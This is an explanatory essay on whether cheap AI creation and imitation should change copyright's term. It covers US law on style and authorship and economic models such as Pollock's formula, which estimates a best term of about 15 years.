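# How Cheap AI Imitation Changes the Best Length of Copyright

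## What copyright protects and what generative AI makes cheaper

Copyright gives the author of an original work the legal right to control copying and several other uses of it for a limited number of years, called the term. It covers works such as novels, songs, films, photographs and software, and in the United States it arises automatically once the author writes the work down or records it. When the term ends, the work enters the public domain and anyone may use it. Economists have long asked how long the term should be, since each extra year gives authors a little more reason to create but keeps some people from the work for a year longer. Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, music or video on request, has reopened the question because it makes it cheaper both to create a work and to closely imitate someone else's.

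Suppose a 40-year-old novelist publishes a detective novel in 2026. She has a recognisable manner: short chapters, dry dialogue and a retired judge who solves the crimes. Anyone with a current chatbot can ask for a new mystery in that manner and start reading it the same day. David Baldacci, a bestselling author, made a similar complaint to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2025, saying that an AI system could generate storylines that ripped off his work. As Giella (2026) reports in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, Baldacci said the discovery felt as though someone had "stolen" everything he had ever created.

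### The rights and where they stop

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Basics* lists the owner's exclusive rights: to reproduce the work, to distribute copies, to perform or display it in public, to transmit a sound recording digitally, and to prepare derivative works. A derivative work is a new work based on an existing one, such as a translation, a sequel or a film version. A novelist therefore decides who may print her book and who may film it. Someone who writes an unauthorised sequel gains little legal protection, because under section 103 of the Copyright Act (available on govinfo) the copyright in a derivative work covers only the new material and does not extend to any part that uses the older work unlawfully.

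A copyright's scope, or breadth, is how much it covers, which can range from exact copies only to characters and close imitations. For imitations, the scope depends mostly on a test called substantial similarity. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains that an owner who sues must prove that the defendant actually copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Two writers who independently come up with the same plot therefore don't infringe each other's copyrights. Substantial similarity is hard to define. Some courts ask whether the two works share a "total concept and feel", and others ask whether an ordinary person would fail to tell them apart.

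The test may also be about to change in the western United States, where much of the film and technology business is based. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region, upheld a jury's verdict for the tattoo artist Kat Von D, but some of its judges wrote separately to question the court's "intrinsic" test, which asks jurors for their overall impression of the two works. Debevoise's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026), a law firm's review, treats those opinions as a sign that the full court may reconsider. Without the intrinsic test, the court would presumably rely more on comparing particular elements, which would tend to help an imitator who captures a work's feel without copying any passage.

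Copyright also leaves ideas, methods, concepts and styles free for anyone to use. The Congressional Research Service notes that outputs "in the style of" an author do not necessarily infringe, because the law generally protects specific works, not an artist's general aesthetic.

For the novelist, this sorts the outputs of a chatbot roughly as follows. If it prints her chapters, it infringes. If it writes a new case for her retired judge, it runs a real risk, since characters sometimes have protection of their own; Disney and Universal are suing the image generator Midjourney on that ground. If it invents a new sleuth and keeps only the short chapters and the dry dialogue, she probably has no claim at all. Proof that the developer trained the model on her book would help her show copying, but it would not help with similarity, which is where her case would fail. (Whether the training itself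 infringes is a separate dispute, which US courts have not settled.)

### How the term grew

The first copyright statute, Britain's Statute of Anne, took effect in 1710, and the United States adopted the same copyright term 80 years later. Congress has lengthened the term several times since.

| Year | Law | Term |
|---|---|---|
| 1710 | Britain, Statute of Anne | 14 years, plus 14 more if the author was still alive |
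| 1790 | United States, first Copyright Act | 14 years, plus a 14-year renewal |
| 1831 | United States | 28 years, plus a 14-year renewal |
| 1909 | United States | 28 years, plus a 28-year renewal |
| 1976 | United States | Author's life plus 50 years; 75 years from publication for works made for hire |
| 1998 | United States | Author's life plus 70 years; for works made for hire, 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first |

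Works made for hire are works that employees create as part of their jobs and certain kinds of commissioned works. The law treats the employer or commissioning party as the author.

Under the 1790 rule, the novelist's book would enter the public domain in 2040, or in 2054 if she renewed. Under the present rule, if she dies at 80, it stays under copyright for 110 years, until the end of 2136. Even the Authors Guild, which represents writers, says in its handbook *The Writer's Legal Guide* (2022) that copyright has grown far beyond what the founders could have foreseen. Congress could not simply go back to the 1790 rule, because treaties set a minimum term.

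The longer term is only part of the change. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, a long-standing critic of copyright's expansion, points out that the 1976 Act turned an opt-in system into an automatic one. *Zombie Copyright* (Lessig, 2026) calls the result "an accidental disaster", mainly because the law now reaches ordinary people who share pictures online. The switch also affects how long works stay protected. Until 1992 the owner of an older work had to register a renewal before the first 28 years ran out, or lose the rest of the term. Books that no longer earned anything therefore tended to enter the public domain early, because nobody had a reason to renew them. Today a book gets the same 110 years whether or not it still sells.

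### What exclusion buys and what it costs

American courts describe copyright as a means to a public end. The Supreme Court has called the owner's reward a "secondary consideration", with the public's benefit from authors' work coming first. Economists reach a similar conclusion by looking at the costs of creating and copying a work, as Lutes (2025), *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, a volume by economists whom the Copyright Office convened, explains. An author pays a large fixed cost to produce the first copy, which a copier avoids. If anyone may copy, competition drives the price down to the cost of making one more copy, which is close to nothing for a digital file. The author may then never recover the cost of creating the work, though one with a long enough head start over copiers may still do so. Copyright solves this problem by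 keeping copiers out, so that the owner can charge more than a copy costs.

Suppose the novelist spent a year on the novel and could have earned $30,000 elsewhere in that time. She sells 2,000 e-books a year at $5 each, so she takes in $10,000 a year and covers her cost in three years. (The figures are invented, and they leave out interest and the fall in sales as a book ages.) Another 1,000 people a year would pay something for the book, but less than $5, so they go without it even though an extra copy would cost nothing to supply. The value they miss out on is the deadweight loss of copyright, which arises when people would pay the cost of a copy but not the owner's price. The $10,000 is not a loss to society, because it only moves from readers to the writer.

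The loss to the 1,000 disappointed readers is justified if the prospect of that income led her to write the book, but it achieves nothing if she would have written it anyway, for pleasure or reputation. Her copyright may still need to last beyond year three. Writers decide whether to write before they know if a book will sell, and the rare success has to make up for the failures, so some income beyond bare cost helps encourage writing. But extending copyright on books that already exist, as Congress did in 1998, cannot have caused anyone to write them.

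A second cost falls on other creators. New works draw on old ones, so a high price for using existing works makes new ones more expensive to create. Lutes therefore describes the best level of protection as a moving target that shifts whenever a technology changes the cost of producing or distributing works.

### Three costs, and which of them fell

Creation cost is the cost of making the first copy of a new work, which is $30,000 for the novelist. Copying cost is someone else's cost of reproducing that work exactly. Imitation cost is someone else's cost of making a close substitute that is not an exact copy.

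In 1790 a pirate printer needed type, paper, a press and workmen. The internet cut the cost of copying almost to zero but did little to the other two costs. A file-sharing site could give away the novelist's book, but it could not write another one like it. The law already prohibited the copying, so the disputes then were mostly about enforcement.

Imitating a novelist's style used to be expensive. Someone who wanted to sell mysteries in another author's style had to be a competent novelist and spend about as many months on a book as the original author did. Copyright does not protect style, but this did the original author limited harm because imitators had nearly the same costs to recover. Generative AI removes that practical protection. Where researchers have estimated the cost of imitation with a model, it is a small fraction of a professional writer's fee. Unlike a file-sharer, someone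 who copies only an author's style has probably broken no law, so better enforcement would not help the author.

The novelist can use the same software to do research, draft a difficult chapter or check her timeline, and her next book may cost her much less than $30,000. Her lower costs favor a shorter copyright term, while income lost to imitations favors a longer one. Suppose AI cuts her creation cost to $10,000. If imitations also cut her yearly income from $10,000 to $5,000, she breaks even after two years instead of three. If they cut it to $2,000, she needs five years. The technology alone doesn't determine which case is more common, and the answer may well differ between detective novels, stock photographs and feature films.

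### Who owns what a model writes

In the United States, often nobody owns the copyright in an AI-generated imitation. The leading case concerns Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who tried to register a picture titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named a program, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author. In March 2025 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against him. *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) holds that the Copyright Act requires a human author, partly because many of its provisions make no sense for a machine. For example, copyright normally lasts until 70 years after the author's death, and a machine has no lifespan. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*.

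Thaler also made an economic argument: without protection for such works, people will have less reason to build and run creative machines. The D.C. Circuit replied that machines do not respond to economic incentives, and that people who create with the help of AI can still claim copyright as authors. The reply works for a novelist who drafts with a chatbot and rewrites heavily. It works less well for someone who contributes only a prompt, because the U.S. Copyright Office refuses protection there too. Its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) concludes that prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the output. The office reasoned that a prompt conveys ideas, which copyright does not protect. It also concluded that human contributions to a mixed work keep their protection and that Congress need not change the law.

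By that reasoning, someone who asks a model for a mystery in the novelist's manner takes only ideas from her, so she probably cannot object to the result. That person also contributes only ideas, and so does not own the result either. The imitation enters the public domain on the day the model produces it. In effect, American law already gives purely machine-made works a copyright term of zero, compared with 110 years for her work. This does little to deter imitators, who have spent almost nothing and so have little to recover.

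The boundary between protected human work and unprotected AI output is still in dispute. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make an image that won first place at the Colorado State Fair, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, and sued when the U.S. Copyright Office refused to register it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* summarises the main argument on Allen's side: photographers get copyright even when chance shapes the picture, so AI users should not have to show precise control. The office replied in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Allen could probably have registered his own edits if he had disclaimed the AI-generated part, and that it has registered thousands of works made using AI. The case was still pending in mid-November 2026. The office relies largely on what applicants tell it, so what it registers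 also depends on their honesty.

Other countries draw the line on authorship differently. In August 2026, India's Copyright Office considered the same picture from Thaler and also refused to list a machine as author. But Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that the registrar found Thaler to be the author because he caused the work to be created, and rejected the application only after he would not amend it.

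People have proposed four main ways for copyright to respond to cheap creation and cheap imitation. One is to shorten the term, because authors who spend less on a work need fewer years of protected income to make it worthwhile. Another is to extend the right to close imitations, because a right against exact copies is worth little when substitutes cost almost nothing. A third is to do both, protecting works against imitations as well as copies but only for a few years. The fourth is to leave the term unchanged and pay creators directly, for instance through a levy on AI companies or a licence at a rate set by law.

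## How economists calculate the best length of copyright

To find the best term, economists measure the benefit and cost of an extra year of copyright in the same units and look for the year when the cost begins to exceed the benefit. The benefit to the author is the easier of the two to estimate, because it depends mostly on how much future income is worth today.

### What a late year of income is worth

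A dollar today is worth more than a dollar in ten years because its owner can invest it. At 6% a year, $1 grows to $1.06 in one year, so $1 due next year is worth about 94 cents now, and $1 due in 50 years is worth about 5 cents. The amount a future payment is worth now is its present value, and the 6% is the discount rate. Someone deciding whether to write a book should add up the present values of each year's expected income and compare the total with the cost of writing it.

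Most works also earn less as they age, and the yearly rate of decline is called revenue decay. The table shows the share of a perpetual copyright's present value that an author would collect under shorter terms, at a 6% discount rate.

| Term | Steady income | Income falling 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 33% | 53% |
| 14 years | 56% | 78% |
| 28 years | 80% | 95% |
| 56 years | 96% | over 99% |

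The American copyright term set in 1790 was 28 years, including renewal. An author whose income from a work falls by 5% a year would get 95% of the value of owning it forever in those 28 years.

Suppose now that sales of the novelist's book, which earns $10,000 in its first year, fall by 5% a year. A perpetual copyright would be worth about $98,500 to her on the day she publishes. A 14-year term would be worth $76,500 and a 28-year term $93,600. The income she and her heirs collect from year 29 to the end of her present 110-year term adds about $4,900. She recovers her $30,000 during the fourth year.

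### The dispute over the 1998 extension

Eric Eldred, who published public-domain books online, challenged Congress's 1998 copyright extension at the Supreme Court as unconstitutional. Seventeen economists, five of them Nobel laureates, filed a brief on his side. In that brief, *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998*, Akerlof, Arrow and colleagues (2002) applied this arithmetic to an author who writes a book and lives another 30 years. The old law gave that author 80 years of royalties and the new law gave 100. At a discount rate of 7%, $1 a year for 80 years has a present value of $14.22. The 20 added years increase that by less than 5 cents, or 0.33%. Making the copyright perpetual would add at most another 0.12%.

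These figures are based on the assumption that a book's income never falls, which makes the extension look better than it is. When copyright owners still had to renew, fewer than 15% did, although renewal cost only a few dollars. In a sample of renewed book copyrights, only 11% still had any commercial value in 1998.

The economists saw almost no benefit in extending copyrights on existing works. They argued that the extra money would not lead publishers to take on new projects, because a profit-seeking publisher already funds every project that covers its cost of capital, borrowing if it has to. The extension also harms readers immediately when it applies to works whose copyrights were about to expire.

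The Court rejected Eldred's claims, but economists went on arguing about the brief. Liebowitz and Margolis (2005), in *Seventeen Famous Economists Weigh in on Copyright*, agreed that extending old copyrights gives no one a reason to create. They were less persuaded about new works, arguing that a small rise in income could bring many of them if many would-be authors are close to the point at which writing pays. They suggested that a little more money might lead someone like Charles Ives, who composed music while working in insurance, to compose full-time.

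They also objected to the way the brief weighed a small future benefit against a small future cost. The author's extra royalties and the extra cost to readers both arrive decades later. But if the prospect of those royalties leads someone to write a book now, readers can enjoy it now, and the benefit to society may be much larger than the present value of the royalties.

Finally, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that some of the deadweight loss from copyright is "productive". If a book exists only because of copyright, readers who cannot afford it have lost nothing, because without copyright they would have had no book. Only the loss on books that authors would have written anyway counts against a longer term.

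The points about timing and productive loss are sound, and a good model has to allow for both. The point about authors on the brink is only a possibility, and depends on the supply elasticity, which is the percentage rise in new works when expected revenue rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 1, the 1998 extension would bring 0.33% more new works. The elasticity would have to be about 15 for the extension to bring 5% more. Liebowitz and Margolis did not estimate the elasticity, and said economists lacked the data to do so.

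Liebowitz and Margolis (2004), an earlier draft of the same article, also disputed how fast sales of successful books decline. Of the 91 bestsellers from the 1920s in its sample, 54% were still in print 58 years later, compared with 33% of the other books. Rufus Pollock, then an economist at Cambridge, replied that being in print gives only a lower bound on a book's sales. Publishers also own many titles, so the average rate of decay is what matters when they decide how much to pay for a new book.

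### The trade-off in Landes and Posner's model

The Eldred dispute was about adding 20 years to the copyright term. Finding the best term overall requires comparing the gains and losses at every possible length. Landes and Posner set out the standard framework for doing this in *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law* (1989). They assume that an author will create a work only if the expected income covers the cost of creating it. Authors' costs differ, so as stronger protection raises income, people with higher costs also begin to create works. The number of works grows until the last one earns just enough to cover its cost.

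Without protection, copiers can also wait and copy only the hits, while the author has to pay for the failures too.

Stronger protection encourages new works, but it also makes it harder to borrow characters, plots and musical ideas from earlier ones, since authors have to pay for permission, search for owners or disguise what they took. Landes and Posner argue that, past some point, extra protection may reduce the number of new works. An author who does not yet know whether she will be lending or borrowing would therefore want a limit on copyright out of self-interest. The best level of protection maximises the value of the additional works minus the loss from restricted access and the cost of running the system.

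Pollock later proved that if some level of protection produces the largest number of works, the best level is always below it. From that level, a slight cut in protection barely reduces the number of works but gives readers more access to every existing work.

Landes and Posner's framework identifies the forces that affect the best length of copyright but does not give a number of years. Their model also implicitly assumes that no works exist yet, so it leaves out the readers who would gain today if copyright on old works expired sooner.

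### Pollock's formula

In *Forever Minus a Day?*, Pollock (2007) tries to calculate the best length of copyright from measurable quantities. Pollock considers the long run, in which authors produce the same number of works every year and readers can enjoy new works along with all earlier ones. Pollock assumes that a work's value to readers, its revenue and its deadweight loss all shrink at the same yearly rate as it ages.

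The calculation needs five quantities. The discount factor *d* is what next year's dollar is worth today, or 1/1.06 at the default rate of 6%. The decay factor *b* is the share of its value that a work keeps from one year to the next, or 1/1.05 at the default rate of 5%. The supply elasticity is *s*. The value to society of a marginal new work in its first year is *y*, with "marginal" meaning that a slightly longer term would just bring the work into being. The average deadweight loss on a work in its first year is *z*. Suppose the term is *T* years and Congress adds one more.

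1. Works that have reached age *T* stay under copyright for another year instead of entering the public domain. Each of them costs readers *z*·*b*^*T*, because the deadweight loss has shrunk as the work has aged.
2. Authors can expect one more year of income. After decay and discounting, it is worth (*db*)^*T* times the first year's income. A perpetual copyright would be worth 1/(1−*db*) times the first year's income, so the extra year raises revenue by the fraction (*db*)^*T*·(1−*db*). At 14 years that is about 2.3%.
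3. The higher revenue brings more works, and multiplying the fraction by *s* gives the percentage increase.
4. Each additional work is worth *y* in its first year and something in every later year, for a total of *y*/(1−*b*). With 5% decay, the total is 21 times the first year's value.

At the best term, the gain from new works just equals the loss on old ones:

*s*·*y*·(*db*)^*T*·(1−*db*)/(1−*b*) = *z*·*b*^*T*

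The factor *b*^*T* appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing by *s*·*y*, and writing θ (theta) for *z*/(*s*·*y*), leaves

*d*^*T* = θ(1−*b*)/(1−*db*)

The cancellation explains why the best term is finite for realistic values. An old work earns little, but readers also lose little by having to pay for it, so its age alone doesn't determine whether its copyright should end. Discounting determines this because an author deciding whether to write gives little weight to income 50 years away, while the readers priced out in 50 years bear their loss in full. The formula also addresses the objection about timing, since step 4 counts the whole value of a new work from the day it appears.

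### Where the 15 years come from

The discount rate is the least controversial input. Pollock considers 4% to 9% plausible, and submissions for the record industry to a British government review used 5% and 9%. For the decay rate, he uses 2% to 9%, based mainly on music-industry data showing rates of 3% to 10%. His own calculations gave similar rates for music and higher ones for books.

Theta is much harder to estimate because nobody has measured the demand for every work or the response of every author. Pollock estimates it indirectly, in three steps.

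Pollock sets the supply elasticity to 1, saying that nothing is known about how it varies with the number of works. He then assumes that a work's value to society is proportional to its sales. Data from Amazon suggest that the marginal book sells only about 12.9% as many copies as the average one, so he takes its value to be 12.9% of the average too. He also needs the deadweight loss on a typical work as a share of the value it provides under copyright. A study of file-sharing by college students put the loss at about 36% of sales, which Pollock converts to between 12% and 24% of value. He uses 12%, which favors a longer term. Theta is then 0.12 divided by 0.129, or 0.93, and the best term is just over 14 years.

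An episode from 1817 suggests that the access loss from copyright can be large. *How Long Should Copyright Last?* (Pollock, 2009) recounts that the poet Robert Southey could not enforce his copyright in *Wat Tyler*, and several publishers pirated it. A book of that length normally cost about ten shillings and had a print run of 500 or 1,000. The pirates charged between about a sixth of a shilling and two shillings, and sold perhaps 60,000 copies. But *Wat Tyler* was a sensational text by a famous author, so its sales are weak evidence about the average book.

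Pollock soon revised the estimate to 15 years. In August 2007, Pollock restored a small term that he had left out, for the value readers gain when the additional works themselves enter the public domain. Pollock (2008), in a later version of *Forever Minus a Day?*, also compares the extra year's income with the income from a *T*-year copyright, where the earlier formula used a perpetual one. The condition for the best term becomes

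*d*^*T*·(1/(1−*b*) − α*B*)/*R* = θ

where α is deadweight loss as a share of the value a work would have with free access, *B* is the sum of the yearly decay factors up to year *T*, and *R* is the same sum with discounting. The newer version is the better one, since an author under a 14-year copyright compares the fifteenth year with the 14 that she already has.

### How far the answer moves

The two versions nearly agree at Pollock's default values but differ at short terms. The results below, which Pollock did not publish, come from putting other values into his formulas. Those for the 2008 version use his default α of 12.5% and are rounded to the nearest year.

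| θ | Yearly decay | 2007 formula | 2008 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 5% | 27 years | 26 years |
| 0.9 | 5% | 15 years | 16 years |
| 1.8 | 5% | 3 years | 9 years |
| 0.9 | 20% | 6 years | 7 years |

With the other inputs fixed, halving θ means doubling the supply elasticity. In the top row, 1% more revenue brings about 2% more works, while in the third row it brings only 0.5% more. Pollock thinks an elasticity between 0.5 and 1.5 is reasonable, which gives best terms from about 8 years to about 21 in the newer formula. He had almost no data to support that range, so the estimate depends on a quantity he mostly had to assume.

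The result also depends, to a lesser degree, on the other inputs. With 2% decay, a 4% discount rate and a deadweight loss of 5%, Pollock gets 52 years. With 8% for both rates and a loss of 20%, he gets six and a half. When he varies the inputs across plausible ranges, 99% of the results fall below 38 years. The journal version, *Forever Minus a Day?* (Pollock, 2009), calls this a 99% confidence interval, but that term overstates the certainty because the spread reflects the ranges Pollock chose. If the true elasticity lies outside his range, the best length may also lie outside the interval.

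The conclusion that present terms are too long holds under a much wider range of assumptions than the 15-year estimate. At the default rates, an 80-year term would be best only if the supply elasticity were around 50, meaning that 1% more revenue would lead to about 50% more works. Even with Pollock's very cautious rates of 1% for decay and 2% for discounting, an 80-year term is too long unless deadweight loss is below about 4% of a work's value. By Pollock's count in 2009, a 15-year term would have put about 75% of 3.46 million books in the public domain, compared with 19% under the existing law.

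### Boldrin and Levine's seven years

According to Pollock, Michele Boldrin and David Levine, two economists who oppose most intellectual property, calculated a still shorter term. In 2005 they used a model of the whole economy to work out that the best copyright term for the United States was 7 years. Their paper *Growth and Intellectual Property* (2006) explains how the size of the market enters such a model. A creator goes ahead with a work if revenue exceeds cost, and revenue depends on the number of customers and the length of protection. If the market doubles, the law can halve the protected share of a work's lifetime value and the same works will still cover their costs.

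Keeping long copyright protection in a large market might be worth it if it would bring in many more valuable works. Boldrin and Levine looked at fiction published in four months of 2003 and 2004, at least 1,200 books a month. In September 2003, 984 of 1,223 titles earned less than $10,000, and the 42 that earned over $50,000 took half of all the revenue. Marginal books, the ones that would be written only with longer protection, therefore add little to the total. Boldrin and Levine conclude that as the market grows, society gains more from cheaper access to books that authors would write anyway than from a few more marginal ones.

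Their data don't show what each book cost to write, so they assume that every book cost the same. They also assume that authors can foresee how well a successful book will sell, which is hard to believe of first novels. Pollock's estimate relies on the same lopsided pattern of sales, so the two results support each other less than results from unrelated evidence would. If readers value obscure books far more than sales suggest, both estimates understate the benefit of a longer term.

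### What the formula leaves out

Pollock acknowledges that he leaves out two factors. One is the reuse of old works in new ones, which Landes and Posner had stressed and which would favor a shorter term. The other is money that owners spend on works after publication, for instance to restore a film, which might favor a longer one.

The formula has other gaps that matter when AI imitation is cheap. It leaves out the cost of creating a work and the size of its income. If every work earned half as much at every age, an extra year of copyright would still add the same percentage to its income, and the best term would stay at 15 years. Lower creation costs would not change the term either. Both results assume that the supply elasticity and the value of a marginal work stay the same. (Pollock's 2007 paper links falling costs to weaker protection, but in a separate, more general model.) The novelist's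 break-even date, by contrast, depends on both her costs and her sales. The formula uses the response of authors as a group to a percentage change in revenue, so it cannot show whether she will cover her costs.

The formula's single rate of decay is another weakness. If imitations make the novelist's income fall by 20% a year while readers' interest in her book fades by only 5%, *b*^*T* no longer cancels. Reworking the formula with two rates and θ at 0.9 gives a best term of between 8 and 9 years in both versions. (This arithmetic is also new, not Pollock's.) An author whose sales fall away early gains little from a fifteenth year of copyright, while readers who still want the book would have to keep paying for it.

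That result may look odd, since it gives less protection to the authors who are losing most. It follows from the model's assumption that the owner faces no imitators until the term ends, after which anyone may copy. Only the length of the term varies, so the model can't be used to compare a longer term with a right that stops the imitations and slows the fall in the novelist's income.

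## The case for shorter copyright because creating costs less

If copyright exists to repay the cost of creating a work, an author whose cost falls needs less protected income, and any protection beyond that excludes readers without serving that purpose. This is the most direct argument for a shorter term, although Pollock's formula for the best term does not include the cost of creation. Lutes states the general principle that market power beyond what is needed to recover costs is inefficient.

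Lower creation costs can greatly shorten the copyright term a novelist needs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one novel in three sells and the others earn nothing, so she will write only if a success would bring in three times her cost. At a cost of $30,000, she needs $90,000 from a success. With sales of $10,000 in the first year, a 5% yearly decline and a 6% discount rate, that takes 23 years of copyright. If AI cuts her cost to $10,000, she needs $30,000, which takes four years.

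Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, go further in *Copyright Should Not Protect Artists From Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They point out that a current model can write a poem for about one cent. If AI can make works as good as people's for far less money, they argue, society has no reason to give people a monopoly on theirs. Their example is the shape of a protein, which scientists once spent months or years working out in the laboratory. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts it in minutes, so giving a monopoly to whoever finds the next one would benefit the public very little.

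Goldstein and Salib did not think novels had reached that point. In October 2025 they judged long machine-written works far worse than the best human ones, and they saw value in keeping copyright for many written works. They also describe a case that would weaken their argument, in which AI can outdo poets in every existing style but cannot invent a new one. Poets would then need some reward for inventing styles. Goldstein and Salib suggest a copyright that covers only provably novel works, as patents do, or contracts under which AI companies pay people for original material. For artists who lose their income, they prefer a universal basic income, because copyright would not help others who lose work to AI, such as a customer service worker replaced by a chatbot.

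### Pollock's result on cost

Pollock tested the intuition in the first half of his 2007 paper, using a more general model than the one behind his 15-year estimate. Protection in this model can mean a longer term or a broader scope. Let *S* be its strength, *N* the number of works and *W* the total benefit to society. At the best level of protection,

*N*<sub>S</sub>·*W*<sub>N</sub> + *W*<sub>S</sub> = 0

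Here *N*<sub>S</sub> is the number of extra works that slightly stronger protection brings, *W*<sub>N</sub> is the value of one more work, and *W*<sub>S</sub>, which is negative, is what readers lose on the works that already exist. Pollock then lets the cost of "originals" fall. By this he means all authorised production, including distribution, which is wider than creation cost. The fall has five effects:

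- Extra protection brings in fewer new works, because more authors already cover their costs.
- More works exist, so one more is worth less to readers.
- Extra protection restricts access to a larger number of works.
- Restricting any single work does at least as much harm as before, and probably more.
- Each new work uses up fewer resources, so its net value to society is higher.

Only the last of these favors stronger protection. Pollock thinks it unlikely to outweigh the rest but cannot rule it out, so his result is conditional. The result is guaranteed if, for example, cheaper production lowers the net value of an additional work.

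The claim that protection brings in fewer new works when costs are low is an assumption, which Pollock defends by appeal to diminishing returns: as creators' profits rise, each further dollar draws in fewer works. Whether that holds for AI depends on how many people are waiting to create something. Suppose 100 people might write a novel, with costs evenly spaced from $1,000 to $100,000, and each expects to earn $50,000. Fifty of them write. A longer term that raises the expected income to $51,000 brings in one more, an increase of 2%. If AI cuts every cost by two-thirds, all 100 write at the original income, and the extra $1,000 brings in nobody.

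But the line of would-be novelists may not stop at 100. If it continues at the same spacing, 150 people write when they expect $50,000 and 153 when they expect $51,000. That is again a 2% increase, so the supply elasticity has not changed, and Pollock's best term depends heavily on that elasticity. Software that turns many readers into writers may well keep the line long, and the case for a shorter term would then have to rest on the other effects.

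AI and the internet have also made unauthorised copies cheaper, which reduces authors' income. Output could therefore rise or fall. Pollock shows that when originals and copies both get cheaper, the best protection still falls if output rises and a condition like the earlier one holds. He believed output had risen, since far more work was available in 2007 than before the digital era, despite easier piracy. He thought those who demanded stronger copyright for the internet had considered cheaper copying but ignored cheaper production.

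### A growing stock of works

Pollock's *Optimal Copyright over Time* (2008), the journal article that includes his result on cost, also finds that the best level of protection falls over time towards a long-run level as existing works accumulate. When a medium is new, as film was around 1900, each new work is valuable and stronger protection restricts access to very few works. Later, a new work adds less to what people can already enjoy, and stronger protection also covers the older works. As an example, Pollock notes that a person could now spend a lifetime on the great books of the nineteenth century or on Hollywood's classics.

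The proof assumes that lawmakers permanently choose one level of protection and that the stock of works, with older works given less weight, never shrinks. Pollock concludes from the proof that a legislature unsure of the best level should err on the low side, because rights are very hard to take away once owners have them.

Governments have instead lengthened copyright, and Pollock blames lobbying by owners whose valuable copyrights are about to expire. Lessig gives a similar account of the 1990s, when record labels and Hollywood had effective lobbyists in Washington and the public had only a few defenders. Such lobbying may be older than copyright. Lunney (2026) recounts in *Reflections on the Use and Misuse of Economic Analysis in Copyright* that, long before the Statute of Anne, the guild that controlled the London book trade warned that unregulated copying would mean no new books.

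Cheaper creation should enlarge the stock of works faster, which seems to strengthen the case for a shorter term, but the theorem does not show how much shorter. Pollock's own estimate of 15 years would stay the same even with ten times as many books, because he assumes that book sales follow a power law, under which the values of the marginal book and the average book fall in proportion as titles multiply. Using the theorem to argue for a shorter term in the age of AI therefore requires assuming that the marginal work loses value faster than the average one, which his sales data do not test.

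### When copying gets cheaper

A US Senate report cited digital technology, longer lives and later childbearing as reasons to extend copyright. Yuan (2005), in *Does decrease in copying cost support copyright term extension?*, tested these arguments by simulating a market for information products. In the simulation, the best copyright term was shorter when copying was cheaper or demand was higher. The results partly supported the argument from longer lives and later childbearing. Because they come from simulating one model, these findings are weaker than a general proof.

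If copying a book costs $3 and the owner charges $5, the markup shuts out only readers who value the book at between $3 and $5. If copying costs nothing and the price stays at $5, the markup shuts out everyone who values the book at less than $5. Readers therefore gain more from the end of a copyright when copying is cheap. The finding on demand fits Boldrin and Levine's point that a larger market lets authors recover their costs sooner.

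New technologies rarely change only the cost of copying. The printing press made each copy of a book far cheaper to produce, and it eventually made books cheaper to research because libraries held more of them. It also made a rival's edition a closer substitute for the author's, since rivals could print faster and with fewer errors.

Suppose anyone may copy the novelist's book and she keeps a tenth of the market. If cheaper copies raise total sales from 10,000 to 100,000, her own sales rise from 1,000 to 10,000, and the markup she needs to recover her $30,000 falls from $30 a copy to $3. Some readers will pay $3 more for the edition that came out first or that she approved, but fewer will if the rival edition is just as good and appears the same afternoon. Lower fixed costs and larger sales favor weaker copyright, closer substitutes favor stronger copyright, and theory does not settle the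 net effect. There is some historical support for weaker copyright, because output grew enormously after the printing press and again after the internet, where people post huge amounts of writing and video without pay. Generative AI greatly strengthens both the case for weaker copyright and the case for stronger copyright.

### What the advocates propose

In *Copyright & AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern notes that the US Constitution lets Congress grant copyrights in order to promote progress, and infers that the law should give "the minimum protection necessary" for that purpose. Gwern argues that the early models did not weaken the incentive to create the works they were trained on, because those works already existed and almost nobody had foreseen the models. For future work, Gwern thinks it is good that the law does not protect style, because an artist whose style a machine can reproduce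 has a reason to invent a new one.

Gwern makes an exception for news. The value of a news story lies mostly in its facts, so an AI system that reads today's paper and summarises it can replace the subscription that paid for the reporting. Gwern worries much less about books, because a summary of *Hamlet* is no substitute for the play. That argument does not address new novels that imitate an author's style. Their effect on the author depends on whether she can develop a second style before the first stops earning money.

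Bertin Martens, an economist, has argued at the think tank Bruegel for weaker protection of both the works used to train AI models and the works the models produce. Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025) give arguments on both sides in a more even-handed survey, *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright*. They warn that negotiating a licence with every small publisher could be prohibitively expensive for AI developers. They also warn of "copy-mining", in which people generate as many melodies or images as they can in order to own the rights. Even where purely machine-made works get no copyright, copy-mining is profitable if courts find infringement on slight similarities and cannot tell which works a machine made. A shorter term or a narrower scope would reduce the value of these collections.

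Chris Dalla Riva, who writes about music and data, suggests in *The hidden cause of cultural stagnation* that the United States cut its copyright terms to the treaty minimum, which he gives as the author's life plus 50 years, or 50 years from publication for works without a named author. His argument is more about old catalogues than about the falling cost of creation. Bruce Springsteen's catalogue sold for $550 million and Bob Dylan's for $300 million, and the buyers commission biopics, promote samples of old hits and file lawsuits to earn the money back. Dalla Riva believes this draws money away from new artists. He shows that biopics and lawsuits have multiplied, but not that fewer new artists found backing as a result.

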